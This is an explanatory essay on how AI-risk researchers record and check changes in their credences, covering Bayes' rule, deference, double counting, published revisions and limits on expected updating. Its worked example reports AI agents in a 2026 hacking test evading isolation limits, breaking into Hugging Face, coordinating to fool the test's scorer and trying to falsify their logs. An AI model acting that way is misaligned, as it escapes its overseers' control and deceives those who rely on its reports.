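# How researchers revise and check their beliefs about AI risk

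## Why beliefs about AI risk are hard to check

Researchers who study AI risk ask, among other things, whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many answer with a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, such as a 10% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe this century. Their answers range from far below 1% to near certainty. Unequal access to the evidence does not explain the spread. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and staff then checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

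A weather forecaster can check her 70% forecasts by counting how often it rained over a year on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on only half of them, she can adjust her later forecasts. A forecast of an AI catastrophe this century can't be checked this way, because the catastrophe will happen once or not at all. If it causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it causes a collapse, survivors would probably have little time for forecasting records. If there is no catastrophe, forecasters will know only when the century ends, and even then they will learn very little. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and another gave 1%. They gave 90% and 99% chances of no catastrophe, so a century without one favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1.

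A good forecasting record on other questions may not make up for the lack of one on AI risk. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues point out that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, may not carry over from a precise question about next year's test scores to a vague one about the coming decades.

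In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, two sceptics imagine forecasters F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. By their calculation, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. The figure is inflated because F and G forecast different events. Rough arithmetic suggests that about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough if they forecast the same events, but no human forecaster answers that many questions either.

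People also tend to be careless with forecasts they don't expect anyone to score. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that its users gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while another set of questions on the site implied about a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. The two events differ, so both figures could be right, but they are hard to reconcile. A commenter had noted that forecasters have no incentive to do well on such questions and that some had joked about betting low on them. A low forecast can earn points if humanity survives, but if it goes extinct, nobody will be left to collect points for a high one.

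The two sceptics conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They do not object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions, and people choosing what to work on need some view of the risk even if no one can grade it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, try to work around the same difficulty, which they call "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". The questions that matter for the long run resolve too late, and those that resolve soon may have little relevance to it. Their partial remedy is reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer, which provides feedback within days. However, this measures skill at predicting other forecasters, so teams that share an error will still score well.

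### Bayes' rule in odds form

If the outcome cannot correct a credence, evidence along the way has to. The standard account of how it should do so starts from conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. To find it, divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the claim supposed:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would happen by then. Because the catastrophe requires the systems, his estimates implied about an 8% chance (5/65) of catastrophe if the systems arrived. He soon decided that 5% was too low, because he expected to put the risk well above 8% once such systems existed.

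The probability of a finding if a claim is true can be very different from the probability that the claim is true given the finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000, when about 8% of people aged 75 or over died, but 57% of those who died were 75 or over. It is easy to confuse the two probabilities when thinking about AI. Someone might reason that if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, today's models would probably deceive their testers, and then become much more worried on learning that a model has done so. But if the deception was nearly as probable without a future catastrophe, it is almost no evidence that one will happen.

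The likelihood ratio puts both halves of that question into one number. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. (Statisticians also call it a Bayes factor.) Bayes' rule then takes its simplest form when one writes credences as odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false:

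odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person has a credence of 10% in a claim, which is odds of 1 to 9 (the numbers here are invented). If she meets evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the ratio is 2, and her odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. Evidence with a ratio of one half would instead take her to 1 to 18, or about 5%. In the deception example, the evidence has a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 85% if it is false, so the ratio is 1.06 and she would move from 10% to 10.5%.

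Suppose a colleague who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, sees the first piece of evidence and fully agrees about its strength. He doubles his odds to 2 to 99, which is just below 2%. Both have reasoned correctly and become more worried, but her odds are still eleven times his. Evidence brings people's estimates together only if it is strong enough to outweigh their starting points, or if they come to agree about the starting points for some other reason.

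In medicine, laboratories can measure the likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test by trying it on people known to be ill and people known to be well. This is a large part of why Bayes' rule is useful there. Doctors who disagree about how common a disease is can still agree about how much a positive result should raise the odds of disease. Researchers can't measure likelihood ratios for AI risk this way, because they have no sample of worlds in which AI did and did not cause a catastrophe. The ratio is therefore a judgement, and two people may disagree about it as strongly as they do about the conclusion. Writing it down at least helps them see whether they are disputing the ratio or the conclusion.

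### Inside view and all-things-considered view

A person can hold two different credences in the same claim without contradiction. Her inside view is the credence she reaches from her own reasoning alone, and her all-things-considered view is the one she holds after also giving weight to what others think. For example, a researcher's own study of the arguments might leave her at 40%. She knows that many careful people have studied the same arguments and reached far lower credences, and she cannot show that her judgement is better than theirs, so she settles on 15%. This lowers her odds from 2:3 to 3:17, which means she has treated the others' opinions as evidence almost four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

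How far to move is disputed. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, takes the very strong position that a person's final credence should be whatever an idealised expert consensus implies, however convinced she is of her own reasoning. This is hard to apply to AI risk because it is unclear who the experts are. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no record as forecasters, while superforecasters have the record but mostly don't know the technology, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. Two equally modest researchers can therefore reach very different credences if one defers to AI researchers and the other to superforecasters.

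Whatever the right amount of deference, mixing up the two credences makes comparisons misleading. If our researcher compares her inside view of 40% with a colleague's all-things-considered 15%, she will see a disagreement that may not exist, since the colleague's inside view could also be 40%. The mix-up can also hide a real disagreement, which is harder to notice. Two people who both report an all-things-considered 15% may have inside views of 40% and 5%, and would then expect quite different results from the next experiment.

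People can also count one person's opinion more than once. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example in which Adam's own view is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 0.4. The average of the three is about 0.53. Suppose Beatrice first averages her view with Adam's and announces 0.6. Charlie treats the announced figures as each person's own view, so he averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis's remedy is to distinguish the view a person reaches alone (the inside view) from the one they hold after deferring to others, and to treat the inside view as usually the more helpful one to report, since others can then combine it with their own. In the discussion under the essay, one reader described unpublished simulations of a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each giving some weight to the average so far. More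 deference made the crowd approach the true weight more slowly, but it improved each member's own guess, up to about 78% deference. The exact figure matters little, since it depends on the reader's assumptions, but the conflict between what helps the individual and what helps the group is plausible.

Other writers call the inside view an "independent impression" or a "credence by my lights". *Independent impression*, a reference entry, traces the distinction to blog discussions in 2008. In the study of forecasting, "inside view" means reasoning from the details of a case, and "outside view" means reasoning from how similar cases turned out. If a person reasons from similar cases without deferring to anyone, her conclusion is still an inside view in the sense used here.

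### The errors that need correcting

Motivated reasoning, reaching a conclusion because one has a reason to want it, is the most familiar of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that giving a high estimate may have become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment, and that the people who go into AI research may be those who already believe AI will change the world. People can also have reasons to find the risk small, such as an income that depends on releasing new models or a history of publicly mocking those who worry. None of this settles who is right, since a motivated belief may be true, but without feedback from outcomes such a belief can last a whole career.

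Deference within a social circle makes errors harder to see. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone has picked up from the same few people.

Early estimates can influence later ones, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two sceptics expect these published medians to become a focal point for later forecasters, especially those rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers. It is therefore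 hard to tell whether someone who gives an estimate of 3% in 2026 reasoned their way to it or remembered the published figure.

Beliefs about AI risk also react to mood and headlines. Carlsmith, in an essay written after the release of GPT-4, describes people who become much more worried after trying an impressive new model. That may be reasonable if the model surprised them. But he asks the reader to imagine someone who was already 80% confident that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would be "scary smart", and whose considered credence in catastrophe was 50% if it was and 10% if it was not. Her overall credence before seeing GPT-6 should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The frightening case does not feel frightening from a distance, however, so she gives catastrophe only a 20% chance in that case and arrives at 18% overall. She then jumps to 50% when the model she expected arrives. Most of that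 jump comes from her earlier failure of imagination. Carlsmith admits to the same mistake, but grants that fear can also mislead people when the danger feels close. For example, someone with a phobia of flying should not trust the estimate of a crash that she makes on the plane.

It is hard to tell a reaction of this sort from learning from the outside. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists Metaculus forecasts of extinction from AI, which rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both launched in that period. The odds rose by a factor of 2.2, as they would if forecasters had seen evidence about twice as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. They may have seen such evidence, but we can't tell from the two percentages what it was.

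### Why revision became pressing, and how the methods fit together

Researchers have little time to correct these faults because new evidence arrives quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling of this length roughly every seven months since 2019. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. Anyone who formed a view in early 2025 and has not revisited it is relying on evidence from systems that are several doublings out of date. Revisiting it would not necessarily make catastrophe seem more likely, because rapid progress in what AI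 can do is weak evidence about whether AI will destroy us for anyone, worried or not, who expected that progress. Sarma and colleagues also note that if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, people may have to make the largest decisions before the questions that divide experts are settled, using whatever credences they hold by then.

To improve those credences, a researcher first writes a dated statement of both her inside view and her all-things-considered view, and defines the catastrophe in question. When new evidence comes in, she records what it changed and by how much. After some months, she can test whether her recorded credences have moved as an orderly reasoner's should. She can also look for questions that will resolve within a few years and whose answers would shift her credence. These provide some of the feedback that she does not get from the main claim.

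Once a researcher has written out her reasoning in a form others can check, she does best to seek out people who expect her to be wrong. Views may still not change. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. As the shorter-term questions resolve, she scores her forecasts against what happened. Throughout, she has to decide how much unfinished work to publish, since publishing early brings criticism sooner but also gives others one more number to anchor on.

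## Recording what a piece of evidence changes

A researcher who writes down a credence of 10% in March and 15% in September has recorded that she changed her mind, but not why. By September she may not remember whether an experiment moved her, or a conversation, or a bad week. To find out later, she needs a short entry for each piece of evidence that she thinks matters, and she should start it before she has seen the details if she can. A complete entry has six parts:

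1. The date, the claim and her credence in it. The claim needs a definition and a deadline, because a later credence in a slightly different claim can look like a change of mind.
2. The evidence, described narrowly enough that she could have said beforehand what would count as seeing it.
3. The probability of that evidence if the claim is true, and its probability if the claim is false.
4. The overall probability she gave the evidence before she saw it.
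5. Her new credence, which she gets by multiplying her old odds by the likelihood ratio.
6. Anything else that moved her, such as a repaired model, a new definition of the claim or a change of mood.

The fourth part is easy to skip because it follows from the others. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

P(E) = P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)

When a researcher updates her credence in a hypothesis H on evidence E, it is worth working out P(E), the probability she gave the evidence beforehand, because it limits how far her credence can rise. Her new credence equals her old one multiplied by P(E given H) and divided by P(E). No probability exceeds 1, so the new credence can't exceed the old one divided by P(E). If she starts at 10% and an event she thought 80% likely happens, she can rise to 12.5% at most. Carlsmith's imagined forecaster broke this limit when she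 went from 18% to 50% after the arrival of a model she had expected.

Surprise alone doesn't justify a change, however. An event that she thought equally unlikely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The sixth part is there because credences change for many reasons besides evidence. If she finds a mistake in her model, she should correct it, but she learns nothing new about AI by doing so. If she widens her definition of "catastrophe" from extinction to include a permanent dictatorship, her credence should go up even without new evidence. If she has slept badly, she should probably wait a few days before changing her credence.

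### The Hugging Face incident as an entry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. Without being told to, the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot" and adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish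 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week afterwards.

Suppose two readers, Nora and Felix, both began July with a credence of 10% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nora had followed earlier reports of models cheating on tests, and she expected something like this by the end of 2026 whether or not a catastrophe lay ahead. Felix had expected present-day agents to keep to their tasks. He thought that if they didn't, it would probably be because AI is much harder to control than he had supposed. Their entries might look like this (the numbers are invented):

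| | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of such an incident if the claim is true | 90% | 40% |
| Probability of such an incident if the claim is false | 80% | 10% |
| Overall probability of such an incident | 81% | 13% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 4 |
| Credence after | 11% | 31% |

Both have done the arithmetic correctly. They already disagreed in June about how AI agents behave, but their identical credences hid it.

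Real readers differed in much the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander took a position close to Nora's. Models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers, and he saw the attack as a natural result of these "priced-in" facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander was baffled that someone who had read the literature on AI risk would react this way. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* describes a change closer to Felix's. A year earlier, its writer had thought there was a good chance that language models would stall, but the incident and their progress in coding persuaded him that the situation was very dangerous. He gave no probabilities,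 so we can't tell how much his view changed.

The entry should also include the circumstances of an incident, because they often affect how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that the attack was much weaker evidence against our ability to align language models (to make them pursue what their developers intend), because OpenAI had disabled the models' own guardrails. Many headlines would leave out that detail. If Felix agrees with the commenter, he should think that agents in this test might well have misbehaved even if AI turns out to be controllable. Raising his probability of the evidence if the claim is false from 10% to 20% would halve his likelihood ratio to 2 and leave his belief in the claim at 18% instead of 31%.

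### Counting the same evidence twice

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. Suppose Felix reads one and multiplies his odds by 4, then reads the other and does it again. His odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 to 16:9, and his credence reaches 64%. If he then reads a newspaper article about the two reports and multiplies by 4 once more, he reaches 88%, even though all three sources describe the same incident.

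The two reports also depended on each other. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR studied and could redact non-public information from its report, while OpenAI's own report drew in part on METR's investigation. But even two investigations with nothing in common would not turn one incident into two. After the first report, the likelihood ratio for the second has to take the first as given:

P(second report given H and the first report) / P(second report given not H and the first report)

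If the incident happened, a second report was likely whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, so this ratio is close to 1.

A second report can still make Felix surer that the incident took place. Suppose the first report left him 90% sure. It follows from his entry that his credence would be 31% if the incident happened and about 7% if it didn't, so after the first report it should be 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 7%, or about 28%. A second report that removed all doubt would raise it from 28% to 31%, a gain of 3 points, compared with the 33 he gained by counting the incident twice.

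New details, however, are new evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she joined METR's investigation. She had not expected so many agents or so much communication between them. She had thought they wanted the answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce those and were trying to fool the scorer. She also had not expected that some agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or that they would try to falsify the logs of their actions. Felix can make a second entry for these findings, as long as he asks how likely they were given that the break-in had happened. If he thinks they were 1.3 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, he moves from 31% to 37%. He shouldn't apply a separate 1.3 to each of the five, because agents that communicate on a large scale are also more likely to cooperate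 and to make sacrifices for one another.

OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning shot also adds nothing to the evidence from the incident itself. According to an article in Lawfare, something real happened and the company then presented it in the best possible light, since warnings about AI's dangers also advertise its power. A researcher can accept this and keep the same ratio for the break-in, because the ratio doesn't depend on what OpenAI calls it.

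### One-sided records and ratios chosen afterwards

A record can also mislead because of what its owner leaves out. Soon after the first news of the attack, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible updates in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). One was a reason to worry more, because the incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. The other two were reasons to worry less, because the Chinese AI model that Hugging Face used in its defence seemed to have done well and nobody appeared to have been harmed. He thought the net effect was unclear and complained that few people paid attention to the reassuring parts.

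Astral Codex Ten disputes both updates. Hugging Face brought in the Chinese model only to analyse the attack after it had succeeded, so Cowen's second update rests on a factual mistake. Alexander compares taking comfort in the lack of harm to a patient with early cancer taking comfort in the fact that his first symptom is a mild cough. First incidents are usually mild whether or not worse ones follow. Suppose an attack like this would be harmless 90% of the time in a world heading for catastrophe and 95% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, which lowers Felix's estimate from 31% to 30%. Cowen was right that harmlessness counts in favour of safety, and right to ask for entries on both sides, but this entry changes the estimate very little.

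The size of the error depends on how much a person leaves out. Suppose three findings come out in one month, one worrying with a likelihood ratio of 2 and two reassuring with ratios of 0.8 and 0.7. Together they multiply the odds by 1.12 and move someone from 10% to 11%. A worried reader who notices only the first goes to 18%, and a sceptic who notices only the other two goes to 6%. After a few months like that, the two will be far apart, even though each reasons correctly from the evidence they recorded. The best protection is to choose sources in advance, for example by recording every result from a particular set of safety tests, including the dull ones.

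Even a balanced record is worth little if the ratios were chosen to fit the conclusion. Felix wrote down his 40% and 10% after he had heard about the break-in, and he may have picked them because 31% matched how alarmed he felt. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones for the first time* shows how strongly alarm can influence a belief. Its writer had put the risk at 5 to 15%, based on what the post calls emotional vibes, and credits the vividness of the attack with removing a "protective emotional buffer". The writer grants that much of it was obvious to many people in AI safety beforehand. The post also gives good reasons for worry, but it doesn't give a new estimate, so neither the writer nor a reader can say how much of the change those reasons support.

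Researchers can avoid this by writing down the ratio before they learn the answer, which is often possible with news. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July and announced on 29 July that outside researchers were assessing the agents' behaviour. Their report came out four weeks later. In the meantime, anyone could have written down how likely the researchers were to find hundreds of agents working together if there would be a future catastrophe, and how likely if there would not. Cotra came close to this with her list of mistaken expectations, but she published it only after she knew the answers. When evidence arrives without notice, the best a researcher can do is mark the ratio as retrospective and trust it less.

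### Four published revisions

Few people publish entries as full as the one above, but several have published accounts of changing their minds that readers can judge by the same standard. The most detailed comes from a blogger who, in June 2025, put the probability that AI would bring "doom" at 37.5% in his inside view and 3.38% in his all-things-considered view. A little over a year later, these figures had risen to 42.22% and 17.42%.

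He explained that most of this rise came from repairing his method. In 2025 he had lowered his inside view with three Bayes factors, one for the long history of failed predictions of doomsday, one for the low estimates of superforecasters and one for the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. Together they divided his odds by about 17. He later decided that the first factor compared AI researchers with cranks and prophets, and that the third had been naive about why insiders keep quiet (many of them had also stopped keeping quiet). He kept the superforecasters but concluded that Bayes' theorem does not say how far to move towards another person's estimate. So he took a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on their 0.88% and 40% on his own 42.22%:

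0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Because he published each step, a reader can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of correcting his method. He would have reached 15.5% with the new method and his old inside view of 37.5%, and 4.1% with the new inside view and the old factors. New evidence therefore accounts for between 1 and 2 points of the 14-point rise, which supports his own explanation of the change.

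The result also depends heavily on the repair. He admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary, and a weight of 80% would have given him 9%. The type of average matters even more. If he had kept the 60% but averaged the logarithms of the odds, a common way to combine forecasts, he would have ended at about 5%, not far from where he started. He also notes that the superforecasters' figure was for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is a weaker condition than extinction. And he measured his rise from 3.38%, although according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he revised his factors during a debate about the earlier post and jumped to 8%. A dated notebook would have recorded that step. His record is still the best of the four, because anyone who disagrees with him can find the specific line they dispute.

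Forecasts of dates need the same treatment. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Part of the change came from new data, and the update lists a switch to METR's newer measurements of task length as the first reason. Part also came from Kokotajlo lowering one of the requirements that the group's model sets for an automated coder. Because the update lists the two separately, a reader who accepts the data but not the lower requirement can
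 and should move her own date less than he did.

This is a very good record because it includes a defined milestone, an old and a new median, reasons, and a plan to repeat the exercise every quarter. The August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported that the forecasts had become only slightly earlier but that the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them. Medians alone would have missed most of that change, so it is worth recording a range as well. Readers cannot work out from these updates how much more they should worry, because the updates don't include an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if automated coders arrive in 2028 instead of 2029.

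One commenter on the April update gave his own dates, then reconsidered them and withdrew part of what he had said, without new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes his explanation that he had mostly just thought more carefully, and his admission that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Someone who kept only his final dates would probably assume he had learned something about AI in between.

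Three years after arguing that language models would not destroy humanity, the economics blogger Noah Smith published a gloomy post about AI, and readers asked what had changed his mind. He wrote in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the simple answer was "I was in a worse mood", because his rabbit was ill. He explained that his mood had darkened his tone about humans one day losing control to something smarter, which he had always expected. But his worry about AI killing people had grown for other reasons, chiefly that AI agents could now write and run software, which he had not foreseen in 2023 and thought he should have. He now feared most that a terrorist would use AI to make engineered viruses, and he remained fairly relaxed about armies of robots.

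Smith's post does the sixth part of an entry well but omits most of the others. He says which dangers he now ranks higher or lower than before, and he distinguishes a development in the world (coding agents) from a gap in his earlier reasoning (he hadn't thought of them). But he gives no probabilities. "A lot more worried" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 30%, so a reader who wants to argue with him has no number to start from.

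Another writer did give numbers. In a post that took him about half an hour, he reported that his credence in doom had fallen from 5% to about 1% and listed eleven considerations. He marked five as lowering the risk, three as raising it and three as unclear. A commenter reasonably replied that he could not see why they added up to a fall that large. The odds fell from 1:19 to 1:99, so the whole list needs a combined likelihood ratio of about one fifth. It would have that ratio if, for example, each of the three items that raised the risk multiplied the odds by 1.2 and each of the five that lowered it multiplied them by 0.65. But the writer supplied no ratios, and two of the five items that lowered the risk were versions of one observation, that many companies are sharing the revenue from AI. He also suspected that he had counted geopolitical conflict twice among the items that raised it.

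His list has another problem. One of the reassuring items is that people have always been prone to predict the end of the world. That may be a good reason for a low credence, but it was just as true when his credence was 5%, so it can't explain why he changed it. Reasons for holding a view are easy to mistake for reasons for changing it. He did, however, present the post as a prompt for discussion and ask readers what he had missed.

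### The objection that a single number hides ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that one number can't express what a person thinks about a catastrophe, as everything so far has assumed it can. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces: one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if none of the other faces has one, or as high as 4/6, if they all do. An estimate of 1/3, based only on the faces you have seen, would leave out that range. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief and the 4/6 your Plausibility. The gap between them is your ignorance, and it shrinks to zero once you have seen every face.

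For AI risk, he proposes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C / (C + N). Two experts can therefore give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. One who says 25% may have no ignorance, with C at 0.25 and N at 0.75. Another may know almost nothing, with C at 0.001, N at 0.003 and I at 0.996. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second, and a government consulting them might reasonably want to know about this difference.

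Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a concerned group gave it 25%. The two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had an N of 0.4995 and the concerned group had an N of 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked them the questions that would settle this, and Lohn thinks it more likely that their Beliefs differed too.

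People who keep point estimates have several answers. The blogger who settled on 17.42% sees nothing wrong with giving a probability to an event that can happen only once. A stronger reply is that a probability can express ignorance through how far new evidence would move it. Suppose you give a star on Lohn's die a probability of 1/3 and then turn over a hidden face. If you go by the proportion of stars you have seen, you will move to 1/2 if the face has a star and to 1/4 if it is blank. Someone who has seen all six faces of a die with two stars also says 1/3, but she has nothing left to learn, so her estimate will not move. A researcher who writes down likelihood ratios for evidence she expects to see is recording her ignorance in this way. She also has a single number to use when deciding, say, whether to change jobs, a decision that the pair of 1/6 and 4/6 would not settle.

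The paired measures also have problems. If someone has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, say C at 0.2, N at 0 and I at 0.8, Lohn's formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. He would say that this person is expressing Belief, not probability. But he also notes that the formula in effect treats ignorance as a starting credence of one half, and a forecaster who thinks extinctions are rare would start far lower.

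Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, Lohn gets a joint Belief in catastrophe of 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard rule divides the conflict between catastrophe and safety in proportion to those weights, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Another adds it to ignorance, which gives 3%. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that analysts may estimate probabilities more accurately because they have had more practice with them, although it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether she is right.

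His method explicitly accounts for double counting. In his example, two experts have Beliefs of 4.5% and 6%, and both are 70% ignorant. If they worked from separate evidence, their joint Belief is about 7.8%, higher than either had alone, because each has evidence the other lacks. If they had read the same articles, the right figure is 5.2%, between the two. Point estimates also need to be corrected for shared evidence.

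The two sides are closer in practice than the title *Beyond P(doom)* suggests, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. A researcher can record both answers next to the credence in each entry. If her credence later rises from 10% to 15%, she can see whether the case for catastrophe grew stronger or the case against it grew weaker.

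## Testing whether changes of mind are orderly over time

After a year of such entries, a researcher has a list of dated credences in the same claim. Some patterns of change are very unlikely for a coherent reasoner, so she can check whether the list looks like a sensible response to evidence even before anyone can tell whether her latest credence is right.

### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

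Suppose that some evidence E will either appear within a year or not. If a person follows Bayes' rule, she will move to P(H given E) if it appears and to P(H given not E) if it doesn't. To find the credence she should expect to have on average, weight each of these by how likely it is. The law of total probability, which adds up a claim's probability over all the possible cases, then gives the result:

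expected future credence = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

So her expected future credence equals her present one. If it were higher, she would have reason to raise her credence today. Evidence with more than two possible outcomes only adds terms to the sum.

People often overlook that a coherent person can predict the direction of her next change of mind, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probability, average out to zero. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% confident that her credence will rise, but only by one point. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so her expected credence after reading the newspaper is still 99%.

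The rule applies only when a researcher changes her mind because of evidence, not because she fixed her model or redefined catastrophe. It also assumes that she trusts her later self, and Carlsmith's phobic flyer is an example of someone who shouldn't.

### How worried can a sceptic expect to become?

The rule limits how likely a large change can be. Suppose a person's credence is p, and let q be the chance that it will ever reach some higher level c. Imagine that she stops updating the first time it gets there. Her final credence is then at least c in those cases and at least zero in all the others, and the average still has to be p. So p is at least q × c, which means that

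q ≤ p / c

Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 5% chance (1/20) to ever reaching 20%, at most a 50% chance to his credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its ever growing tenfold. If he thinks he has a one in four chance of being at 20% by 2030, he is contradicting himself, because he should already be at 5% or more.

This limit makes very low credences hard to hold consistently. Carlsmith considers a sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million. She should give at most a one in ten thousand chance that her estimate will ever reach 0.2%. Another of his sceptics stays below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for catastrophe. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that publication would raise his estimate above 1%, then he should already be above one in a thousand. The limit also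 applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

Carlsmith doesn't think people should apply this limit mechanically. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40 a moment later, and her questioner accuses her of an almost impossible update. But she has learned nothing in between and, like most people, is bad at producing tiny numbers. The essay's own history supports his point, since it first converted 0.00002% into one in five hundred thousand, a commenter corrected this to one in fifty million, and the right answer is one in five million. The limit is more useful for credences like 1% or 5%, where people have some feeling for what the numbers mean.

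### Carlsmith's case for worrying in advance

The essay's main argument applies the expected-credence rule to fear. Many people accept that AI will become much more capable. They would be frightened to see the systems of 2030 today, but they are fairly calm because those systems don't exist yet. If they expect to be frightened later, and think the fear would be justified, they should be worried now.

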